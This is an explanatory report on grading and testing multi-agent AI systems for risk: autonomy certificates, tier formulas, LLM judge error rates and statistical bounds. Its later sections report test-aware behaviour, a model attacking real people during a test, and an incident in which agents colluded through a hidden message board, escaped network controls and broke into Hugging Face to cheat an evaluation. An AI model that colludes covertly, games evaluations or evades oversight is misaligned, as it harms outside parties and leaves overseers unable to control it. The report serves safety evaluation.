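Most schemes for grading a design give a lot of weight to how freely the agents act. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels follow the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | A claims agent at this level |
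|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | helps on request while a claims handler plans and does the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | shares the tasks with the handler, who can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | runs the claim itself but asks the handler for advice and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | contacts the handler only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important action |
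| L5 | Observer | decides everything, while the handler can only read the logs and switch it off |

The level is separate from capability. A very capable agent can run at L2 if its developer makes it share the work, and a weak one can run at L5 on a simple task.

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would need renewal if the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment.

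Certificates could help a developer decide which agents to combine. Feng and colleagues expect a team of only L1 agents to wait idly for instructions, and a team of only L5 agents to communicate little and be hard to steer or audit.

However, a certificate might mislead a buyer about human oversight, because the "user" in these definitions can be another agent. In the claims team, the orchestrator is the cost agent's user. A cost agent that asks the orchestrator to approve its important decisions is at L4 even if no person sees them. If the orchestrator runs at L5, the whole team works without human involvement, although most of its agents may be certified at L4 or lower. The insurer would have to trace each request for approval up the chain until it reached a person.

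A complete design grade needs more than autonomy. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, have an assessor score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

- **Freedom to act:** autonomy, scope of decisions, authority to take actions, and control over other agents.
- **Possible damage:** number of systems within reach, number of people affected, whether actions are reversible, and whether one action sets off the next.
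- **Information:** length of memory, sensitivity of the data, harm from combining pieces of data, and routes by which data can leave.

An agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or runs at L5. It goes into Tier 1 if it scores 1 on every dimension, and otherwise into Tier 2. A borderline agent at L3 or L4 moves up from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The recommended controls for Tier 1 are documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 adds outside validation and continuous monitoring.

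ARC also averages the twelve scores and assigns Tier 2 if the average is 1.5 or more. This rule never changes the outcome, because an average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or higher, which is enough for Tier 2 anyway. In effect, the highest score decides the tier, which Liu and colleagues intend so that minor risks don't hide a serious one. Their example of a decision-support system averages 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

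With this rule, a single wrong score can change the tier, and one of the paper's examples seems to contain such an error. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as carrying out purchases, payments and claims. ARC's rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, but the example gives these agents a 1, which the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory agents. The example therefore puts them in Tier 2, while an insurer following the rubric would put them in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may reach different results.

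Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a formula instead. It is for financial firms, and its tiers run in the opposite direction, with Tier 1 as the riskiest:

*R* = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact is scored from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 to the tool score, and each tool that does something irreversible, such as a wire transfer, adds up to 5. The tool score is capped at 20. The highest possible overall score is 38. Tier 1 starts at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2.

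The cap on tool points keeps a long list of harmless tools from inflating the grade. A document-indexing agent with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 scores 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3. Adding the uncapped tool points to impact times autonomy would give it 32, close to the scores of agents that execute trades.

But multiplying impact by autonomy can understate the risk of a high-impact agent with low autonomy. Suppose an agent has the maximum impact of 10 and an autonomy of 3, which means that a person reviews its logs once a day. Its score can't exceed 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, so it can never enter the riskiest tier, even though a daily review may come too late to reverse a trade or a payment. ARC would put the same agent in its top tier based on its authority alone.

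### Grading tested behaviour

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a service called RiskRubric that grades language models from A to F. It scores each model from 0 to 100 in six areas (transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation) and turns the scores into letters.

A letter grade is easy for a buyer to use, but it can hide a low score in one area. If a model scored 95 in five areas and 35 in privacy, its plain average would be 85, which looks respectable. An insurer that handles medical records would care more about the privacy score than the average.

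A model's grade is also a limited guide to a team built on that model. Three reviewer agents running on the same A-rated model all get an A, even if they all miss the same errors. The TAMAS results showed how much one model's score can depend on how the agents are arranged. The Alliance has drafted an extension of RiskRubric to agents, which makes sense because an agent's tools and instructions affect what it does. But grading agents one at a time would still not show how they interact.

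Tests can also check a claim about design. To find an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. In each later round, a user does more, starting with approvals and then advice, until the agent reaches a required success rate. If the insurer requires 90%, a claims agent that handles 70% of test claims correctly alone, 80% with approvals and 93% with advice would be at L3.

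This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much it seeks. A careless agent that rarely asks for help could fail the early rounds by making mistakes and receive a low autonomy level, as if its developer had designed it to consult people. That error would be dangerous in a certificate that sets an upper limit on autonomy. A tester could avoid it by also recording how often the agent acted without asking.

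Behaviour can change after the test, so Narayanan and Nagaraj also grade agents while the agents are working. Software converts an agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers. It averages these lists over a set of approved runs (at least 500 for the riskiest agents) and compares the result with the average of the latest 100 runs. If the drift between the two averages exceeds a threshold, the agent gets a "soft flag" and a person reviews it. If the drift exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, the agent gets a "hard flag" and stops work.

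The grade depends heavily on how the threshold is set. Even if the agent hasn't changed, an average over 500 approved runs and an average over 100 runs will differ a little by chance, and this difference grows with 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut is to split the 500 approved runs in half and compare the halves. But the difference between the halves grows with 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, so the threshold is too low. In a simulation, the shortcut flagged unchanged agents in the riskiest tier about 90% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. A threshold based on the right sample sizes flagged none of ten unchanged agents and all seven altered ones.

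The simulation used artificial numbers in place of real reasoning, and the alterations were large, so the clean result is weak evidence of accuracy in practice. Narayanan and Nagaraj also caution that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

### Combining the members' grades

Many schemes grade a whole team by combining its members' grades. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* explains how one commercial security product does this. The product adds up points for the risks it detects in an agent: 100 for each critical risk, 50 for each high one, 25 for each medium one and 10 for each low one. A total below 25 is graded Low, 25 to 74 Medium, 75 to 149 High, and 150 or more Critical. An agent with fifteen low risks is therefore Critical, while an agent with one critical risk is only High.

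A parent agent, which delegates work to others, gets its own score plus the average score of its children. Suppose the insurer's orchestrator has no risks of its own and manages ten subagents, one with a score of 90 and nine with a score of 10. The orchestrator gets

0 + (90 + 9 × 10)/10 = 18,

which is Low, although one of its subagents is High. If the insurer adds ten more subagents with a score of 10, the orchestrator's score drops to 14. The risky agent is as risky as before, and the larger team offers more ways for its mistakes to spread.

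For a whole platform, Palo Alto Networks uses a weighted average in which a Critical agent counts 64 times as much as a Low one, a High agent 16 times and a Medium agent 4 times. The ten subagents then get (16 × 90 + 9 × 10)/(16 + 9) = 61.2. Other rules take the worst member's score, as ARC does with its tiers, or add up all the scores. The same ten agents can land in any of the product's four bands:

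| Rule | Calculation | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (90 + 9 × 10)/10 | 18 | Low |
| Weighted average | (16 × 90 + 9 × 10)/25 | 61.2 | Medium |
| Worst member | 90 | 90 | High |
| Sum | 90 + 9 × 10 | 180 | Critical |

Weighting reduces the dilution but doesn't prevent it. In one of the company's examples, a platform has two Critical agents, averaging 180 points, and 300 Low ones with 10 points each. The page gives the score as 141.6, or High, but the company's own formula gives (2 × 180 × 64 + 300 × 10)/(2 × 64 + 300) = 60.8, which is Medium. The next example, which adds five High agents, contains a similar mistake, and its correct score is 67.0 instead of 135.0. The company presumably expected such platforms to be rated High. Its formula rates them Medium because the 300 Low agents together have more weight than the two Critical ones, even though each Critical agent counts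 64 times as much as a Low one.

A sum has the opposite bias, because it would give large teams bad grades merely for being large. Sixteen agents with one low risk each would add up to 160 points, or Critical. OWASP's warning against averaging AIVSS scores applies here too. The step from 5 to 6 on such a scale may not increase danger as much as the step from 9 to 10, in which case neither an average nor a sum has a clear meaning.

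Taking the worst member's grade avoids most of these problems. It needs only a ranking, and adding harmless agents can't improve the result. It's probably the best of the four rules for first deciding how closely to examine a team. But it can never give a team a worse grade than its worst member. ARC partly addresses this, since an agent that orchestrates a whole fleet scores 3 for control over other agents, which puts the team in Tier 3. A group of peers has no such agent. ARC otherwise covers coordination between agents only in a checklist, which affects the recommended controls but not the tier. Liu and colleagues plan to cover multi-agent systems more fully in a later version.

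### Following risk through the network

None of those four rules accounts for dependencies between agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw the agents as a network, with an arrow from each agent to the agents that use its output. When an agent fails its behavioural test, every agent downstream of it becomes "blocked" and stops working. Each downstream agent's risk score also rises by 15 points for every failed agent upstream of it and by 5 for every blocked one.

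In the simulation, one trading agent in a set of 17 fails. A position monitor that uses the trading agent's output rises from 20 to 35 points. An alerting agent that uses the monitor's output rises from 16.4 to 36.4, because one agent upstream of it has failed and another is blocked. Of the other 16 agents, six stop and ten carry on. The number of points an agent gains measures how deeply the failure affects it but does not decide whether it stops. Otherwise, a high-risk agent could be shut down for its design alone, with nothing wrong upstream.

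Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the rule blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure. The proof is about the rule, so it doesn't show that real errors spread this way. In EAIR's sales test, later steps caught most of the false statements, so blocking everything downstream would have been excessive. But in Barrak's three-agent chain, later agents corrected few of the first agent's errors. A more accurate rule would adjust the penalty at each arrow by how often the receiving agent catches a mistake, which a test could measure.

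The method also contains failures less well in teams with an orchestrator. The 17 agents had four separate starting points and few connections, so any one failure could affect only a minority of them. In the insurer's team, the document reader reports to the orchestrator, which then instructs everybody else. If the reader fails, the orchestrator and every agent that takes its next instruction are downstream of the failure, so the whole team stops. This may be the safe choice, but the grade then doesn't help decide which parts could keep running.

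Some risks do not follow the network's arrows. Three reviewers built on one model may share a blind spot even if none of them uses another's output. The network would show them as unconnected, so if one failed its test, the other two would keep their scores. It would help to add the shared model to the network, with an arrow to each reviewer, and to do the same for a shared file or budget.

Even then, the arrows would show that the reviewers might fail together but not how often. Any rule that uses only the members' grades must give the same grade to a team whose reviewers share a blind spot and a team whose reviewers are equally accurate but make independent mistakes. The team's grade therefore has to include a separate measurement from testing the reviewers together. TrinityGuard includes tests of whole runs, but they make up less than a third of its overall score.

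## How much does a score or grade prove?

Suppose the insurer gives its three reviewers 300 invented claims, each with an error, and the team catches every error. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A team that misses one error in 200 on average would still have a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of catching all 300.

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a *95% upper bound*, which here is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. For *n* independent runs, it is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless *n* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

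| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 2,000 of the insurer's proposed payments contain an error each year, a 1% failure rate means 20 wrong payments. The insurer may accept that. If not, it needs 3,000 runs without a failure, rather than 300, to lower the bound to two wrong payments. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to 1.6%.

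The same arithmetic applies to tests that a system always fails. Wang and colleagues report many scores of 0 out of 6 for TrinityGuard's four example systems. A system whose true pass rate is 39% would score 0 out of 6 one time in twenty. If the four systems are alike, their results can be pooled. Their combined score of 0 out of 24 on group hallucination lowers the upper bound on the true pass rate from 39% to 12%.

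Differences between the systems are harder to establish. The research system passed two of its eight cases on cascading failure, which is compatible with a true pass rate from 3% to 65%. Those were the only passes among the four systems' 32 cases. If all four were equally good, both passes would still come from the same system 23% of the time, so the research system's lead is weak evidence that it is better.

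### Runs that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, but a tester might write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times. If the reviewers catch the error in a burst-pipe claim once, they will probably catch it in most of the other 29 runs, so those runs add little evidence.

The formula for debating agents that make correlated mistakes also works for correlated runs. If the correlation among each scenario's 30 runs is 0.2, those runs are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or 4.4, independent runs. All 300 runs are then equivalent to about 44 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to about 7%. Running each scenario 60 times would raise the equivalent total from 44 to only 47, whereas writing ten more scenarios would double it from 44 to 88. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because there are no failures to compare, and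 has to estimate it from earlier tests or assume a value.

Treating related tasks as independent can also make equally good systems appear to differ. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. Treating all the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of the simulations. Comparing the systems project by project reduced this to 3.5%.

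Another simulation in the same paper covers testers who keep checking the results and stop when the results look decisive. Over 3,000 runs, the usual 95% interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of cases. An interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of cases, but was wider. A tester who wants the narrower interval should fix the number of runs in advance.

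### How often judges are wrong

So far, we have assumed that the failure counts are correct. But an LLM judge that counts failures can miss violations or report ones that didn't happen, and recent studies have found many errors of both kinds.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work were safe. About half were unsafe. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 74% and flagged about 23% of the safe runs. Both were right about three-quarters of the time overall, so accuracy alone doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is much stricter. The records are deliberately hard. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on them and 91% on an older set. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both now have successors.

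Newer models can also judge badly. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with human annotators on 30 runs of one benchmark. The committee agreed with the humans on 24 runs, but it found only one of the five violations the humans had found. A judge that approved every run would have agreed on 25. The committee's true detection rate is very uncertain because there were only five violations, but the example shows why a suite should report missed violations and false alarms separately when violations are rare.

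Long runs seem especially hard for AI judges to grade, and group tests almost inevitably produce long logs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges caught 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of runs and 18–48% in the longest. These judges used older models, and length may not be the only cause. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which meant tracking every action through a long log.

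Judges can also be too strict. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, an old Claude model judged 855 responses. It wrongly labelled 112 safe responses as unsafe and missed only two unsafe ones. As a result, it labelled 34% of the responses unsafe, compared with 21% for human annotators.

An evaluation can also fail because of how it uses the judge's verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the automatic release check reported none. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about similar problems with baskets or order confirmations, but its scoring form had no category for them, and it filed 113 under "brand voice". The release check did not use the form anyway and was triggered only by crashes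 and a few fixed rules. A better model would not have fixed this, so a developer should measure the error rate of the whole procedure as well as the judge's.

A program is better than a language model at checking whether a precise rule was broken. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave a language model the full record of each run and the source code of the grading program. The model still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program caught. Adding the audit logs didn't help.

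### When people disagree too

People sometimes disagree with a judge because the case is unclear. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people labelled 160 runs as safe or unsafe and gave the same label to 80% of them. The judge agreed with individual people 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, five people labelled 100 runs. The judge reported violations in nine runs where the majority saw none, but in eight of those runs one or two of the five people had also seen a violation.

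Group tests have this problem too. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reviewed 100 runs by teams of agents. Their agreement on whether an agent had made up a value was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge agreed better with the experts' majority (0.71) than the experts did with one another.

Human reviewers also miss defects. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two reviewers independently checked 80 of the coffee agent's conversations and disagreed about eight. In seven of those eight, one reviewer caught a real defect that the other missed. A human baseline from one reviewer therefore probably understates how many violations the judge missed.

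### How judge errors move the score

Let *s* be the share of real violations that a judge catches and *f* the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the suite will report

reported rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The table applies this to the two ATBench judges and to a hypothetical lenient judge that catches one violation in five and never raises a false alarm.

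| True failure rate | GPT-5.4 reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro reports | Lenient judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 23% | 0% |
| 5% | 42% | 25% | 1% |
| 20% | 49% | 33% | 4% |
| 50% | 63% | 48% | 10% |

So the same system could appear to fail 1% or 42% of its tests, depending on the judge. The finding of no failures at the start of this section is also weaker evidence if it came from the lenient judge. If that judge flagged no failures in 300 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be 5%. The rate could be about 34% if the runs instead came in ten groups of 30.

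A tester who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

For GPT-5.4's reported 42%, this gives (0.42 − 0.396)/(0.871 − 0.396), or about 5%. But the estimate of *f* comes from only 503 safe runs and could be off by about four percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to roughly 14%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction doesn't help when the check reports zero. The system may be safe or the check may not work, and only independent evidence can distinguish the two.

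Applying the same correction for a judge's missed failures to several systems can also rank them wrongly. Suppose a judge catches 50% of failures in long runs and 90% in short ones. Team A works in long runs and fails 20% of the time, so its measured failure rate is 10%. Team B works in short runs and fails 15% of the time, so its measured rate is 13.5%. Team A looks better even though it fails more often, and dividing both rates by the judge's average detection rate would not change the order.

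Ameur and colleagues prove when such reversals happen and simulate a comparison of four agents. Correcting every agent's score with the same error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and the least accurate score was off by about 25 percentage points on average. Correcting the judge with human labels on a random sample of runs kept the average error under 0.3 points. These results are simulated, but the remedy relies on random sampling and doesn't require the judge to be equally accurate for every agent. The insurer would need to pay staff to read some of the logs from every system it compares.

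### What an average hides

Even when the judge is accurate, an average pass rate or a letter grade can hide a total failure on one risk. A system that passes 95% of the tests for each of nine risks and none for the tenth averages 85.5%, the same as a system that passes 85.5% for every risk. Reporting the lowest pass rate next to the average would distinguish the two systems.

If every risk has the same number of test cases, the average pass rate is the share of all tests passed. An average of severity scores such as OWASP's AIVSS has a less clear meaning, because these scores are *ordinal*, which means they only rank flaws. For example, flaws scoring 4, 7 and 9 could cost an insurer $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million.

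| System | Scores of its two flaws | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 9 | 6.5 | $1,001,000 |
| B | 7 and 7 | 7.0 | $20,000 |

B has the worse average, although A's flaws would cost 50 times as much. These costs are invented, but they follow the order of the scores, so they are consistent with an ordinal scale. This is why OWASP warns against averaging.

### Do different tests agree?

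If safety were one general quality, different suites would rank models in roughly the same order. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* tested this by comparing twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys instructions planted in its data, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target.

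The analysis measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. *W* was 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results, so there was no sign of agreement. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench, yet the planted instructions in AgentDojo worked on it every time.

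This is weaker evidence of contradiction than it looks. Ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them or be usefully compared with the other test of the same risk. The other benchmarks measure different risks, and a model may well refuse criminal requests but follow instructions planted in text it reads. Within AgentDojo, the model rankings in four workplaces agreed closely, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92.

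The AgentDojo results also need checking. Attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only about half the time against some smaller open models. The explanation in the analysis is that highly capable models follow all instructions, including planted ones. Reading the benchmark's security score backwards would produce the same pattern, and the conclusion depends on which explanation is right. Calculated from the published scores and corrected for ties, *W* is about 0.19. If the AgentDojo ranking were reversed, *W* would be about 0.56, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

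None of the four benchmarks tests groups of agents. The best evidence on groups still comes from EAIR's five office tests, where a model's rank on one risk only weakly predicted its rank on another. Until there is better evidence, a buyer should treat a score as evidence about the risk tested and little else.

### Would another assessor give the same grade?

Grades based on a design or a flaw depend on people's judgement, and a small difference in judgement can change the grade. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, a factor sum of 4.0, no mitigation and the default threat multiplier has an AIVSS score of 6.9, or Medium. If a second assessor rates one of the ten factors as "full" instead of "partial", the score becomes 7.2, or High. OWASP treats a difference across a band boundary as meaningful, even though one debatable rating can cause it.

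If two assessors agreed on each of the ten factors 90% of the time, and agreement on one factor was independent of agreement on the others, they would agree on all ten only 35% of the time. Their grades would match more often than that, because some differences cancel out and many are too small to change the grade. To find out how often grades match, several assessors would need to grade the same systems without consulting one another. The 80% agreement in ForesightSafety-SAGE is for verdicts on single runs, not for grades of systems.

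### Do grades predict incidents?

A grade would prove most if systems with bad grades later caused more harm than systems with good ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for agents, nine of them mainly about multi-agent risks, and reports that nobody has validated the benchmarks' results against data on real incidents. So a score of 90% may accurately measure performance on the test, but nobody can convert it into an expected number of incidents per year.

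A study of whether risk grades predict incidents would need many systems. If 10% of High-risk systems and 5% of Low-risk ones had an incident in a year, researchers would have to follow about 430 systems of each grade for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need companies to report incidents consistently, and they would have to record the controls that owners add after grading. If owners add controls to every High-risk system, those systems may end up with no more incidents than the others, which would make a useful grade look worthless.

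The main defence of grades is that they can be useful without predicting incident rates. OWASP presents AIVSS as a way to decide which risks to deal with first, which only requires the ranking to be right more often than not. An insurer with forty known flaws and time to fix ten is better off with a rough ranking than with none, as long as it doesn't assume a 7.2 is reliably worse than a 6.9.

Grading can also lead an owner to collect or share facts that they otherwise wouldn't. To fill in the AIVSS factors, somebody has to find out whether an agent keeps memories between sessions and which tools it can use without approval. But publishing only the letter or number loses this benefit. A result such as "no failures in 300 runs across ten scenarios, scored by a judge that caught 16 of 20 known violations" is much more useful to a buyer, who can find in it most of what they need to work out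 how high the failure rate could still be.

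## What can tests before deployment miss about coordinated behaviour?

A result such as "no failures in 300 runs" holds only for the conditions in those runs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests set a lower bound on capability, since a system that completes a task can do at least that much. It's unclear how far the result carries over to another setting. For a group of agents, the setting includes who the other agents are, how many there are, how long they have been running and whether they suspect they are being tested. All of these can change once the insurer's team starts handling real claims.

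### Partners nobody tried

Suppose agents of 20 types may meet in groups of five, where a type is a particular model with particular instructions and tools. A group can contain several agents of the same type, so the number of possible groups is

24!/(5! × 19!) = 42,504.

Running each group 300 times would take about 12.8 million runs for one scenario and 128 million for ten. If it also matters which type of agent fills which of the five roles, such as the customer's agent or the garage's, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, arrangements.

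The tester can test a sample instead. If 300 randomly chosen groups each complete one run without failing, the average failure rate across all groups is probably below 1%. But there could still be 425 groups that fail every time, and real groups don't form at random. If one of those 425 groups includes the most popular customer assistant and the largest garage chain's agent, the insurer could see the failure every day.

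Many failures need only two particular agents, such as one that exaggerates and one that believes it. Looking for these takes far fewer runs. With 21 well-chosen groups of five, every type of agent meets every other type at least once, and with eight more, every type also meets a copy of itself. One run per pair is weak evidence, and this method can miss failures that need three particular types, but it is still a better use of 29 runs than testing one team 29 times. The debate experiments with small open models showed that the choice of partner can matter a lot.

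### Effects that need a crowd

Some failures depend on the number of agents, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a queue with requests. The number of agents also affects whether a bad habit spreads, as a simple model from epidemiology shows.

Suppose an agent leaves a message that recommends a forbidden shortcut. Each of the other agents has a 0.5% chance of finding the message, taking the shortcut and leaving a similar message.

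| Agents sharing the environment | Average number that follow the first agent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 6.0 |

If each agent attracts fewer than one follower on average, the habit usually dies out, but above one, each round of followers tends to be larger than the last until few agents remain to join. In a group of ten, about 96% of first messages would attract nobody, so a small test would almost always show no spread. The 0.5% chance is invented, and real agents aren't all equally likely to meet, but the model shows why a tester can't scale up the result from ten agents to 1,200.

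### Agents and environments that change

Tests are also short compared with the months or years a system may be in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before letting its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long runs with network access were hard to test in so little time.

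Agents that keep memories can change without anyone updating them. After six months, a claims agent might have learned that the reviewers never question payments below $500 and started splitting larger payments. A test with fresh agents would not show this.

Test results go out of date when an agent is updated. In the example with 20 types, a new version of one type affects the 8,855 of 42,504 groups that contain it. The insurer can decide when to update its own agents, but it may not know when a customer's agent has changed.

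The environment can also carry information from one run to the next. Clearing an agent's memory doesn't remove the files, messages or accounts it left behind, and a later agent may find them.

### Agents that suspect a test

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test of an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

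An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, because it expects somebody to be watching, or worse, because it thinks nobody real will get hurt. Let *r* be the share of runs in which agents believe they are in a test, *a* their failure rate in those runs and *b* their failure rate when they believe the situation is real. The tester then measures

failure rate = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

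If *r* is 80%, *a* is zero and *b* is 5%, the suite reports 1%, a fifth of the rate to expect from agents that take the situation as real. If *r* is still 80% but *a* is 10% and *b* is 1%, the suite reports 8.2%, about eight times the rate to expect from such agents. Readers can't tell from the overall score whether it is too low or too high.

A tester might try to estimate *r* by reading the agents' reasoning, but recent evidence suggests that this is unreliable. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the model in simulated copies of that test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an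 attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

If an agent writes that "this is only a test", that is weak evidence that it would have behaved well outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This seems right for deployment decisions, because an agent that wrongly concludes during a test that its targets are fake could make the same mistake in deployment.

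Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could the newer models recognising evaluations more often. Evaluators could separate these explanations by varying the clues that reveal a test, such as how lifelike the invented customers are. If behaviour gets worse as the clues disappear, recognition probably explains part of the improvement.

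Agents can also be wrong about a test because the testers are wrong about it. Anthropic investigated four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

### OpenAI's agents find one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a suite of 898 tasks that measures whether agents can find and exploit software security flaws. It wanted to measure the full abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own isolated environment without direct internet access. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in OpenAI's products, and without the products' system prompts (standing instructions)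 or automatic review of risky actions.

But the runs shared an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, during training, some agents had started leaving notes there to ask other agents for files they couldn't get. Others found the notes and replied, and the service became a message board. In late June, agents in ExploitGym took control of the service, and on 4 July their activity made it unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

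The next day, agents set up a new message board by a different method. Some agents then got past the network controls and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its live systems, using security flaws and login details that people had accidentally exposed online. Agents posted their findings on the message board, and agents in other runs built on them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

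The research model was responsible for most of the activity. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* cites an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents worked together through the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

Difficult tasks played a large part in this behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. A suite of easy tasks with a short time limit could have missed the behaviour almost entirely.

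OpenAI also traces the behaviour to training. Its models learn to work with subagents through an official collaboration tool, and OpenAI believes this habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, became much more common.

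How much the group itself contributed is less clear. Anderson points to an agent that justified continuing the attack by citing "peers doing it", and to agents that used methods others had discovered. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may mainly have encouraged and equipped agents that were misbehaving anyway.

Anderson also argues that such groups will tend to form around ambitious goals, because an agent that needs more resources than it has is more likely to recruit others. The incident only partly supports this, since agents did mostly look for help after getting stuck, but the group's goal never went beyond getting the answers to its test.

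People saw some of the signs early. An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert connected it to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and advised that the run didn't have to stop. Even after the July outage, the incident leaders did not realise what the communication between agents meant. Similarly, the coffee company's judge noted defects that its scoring form had no category for.

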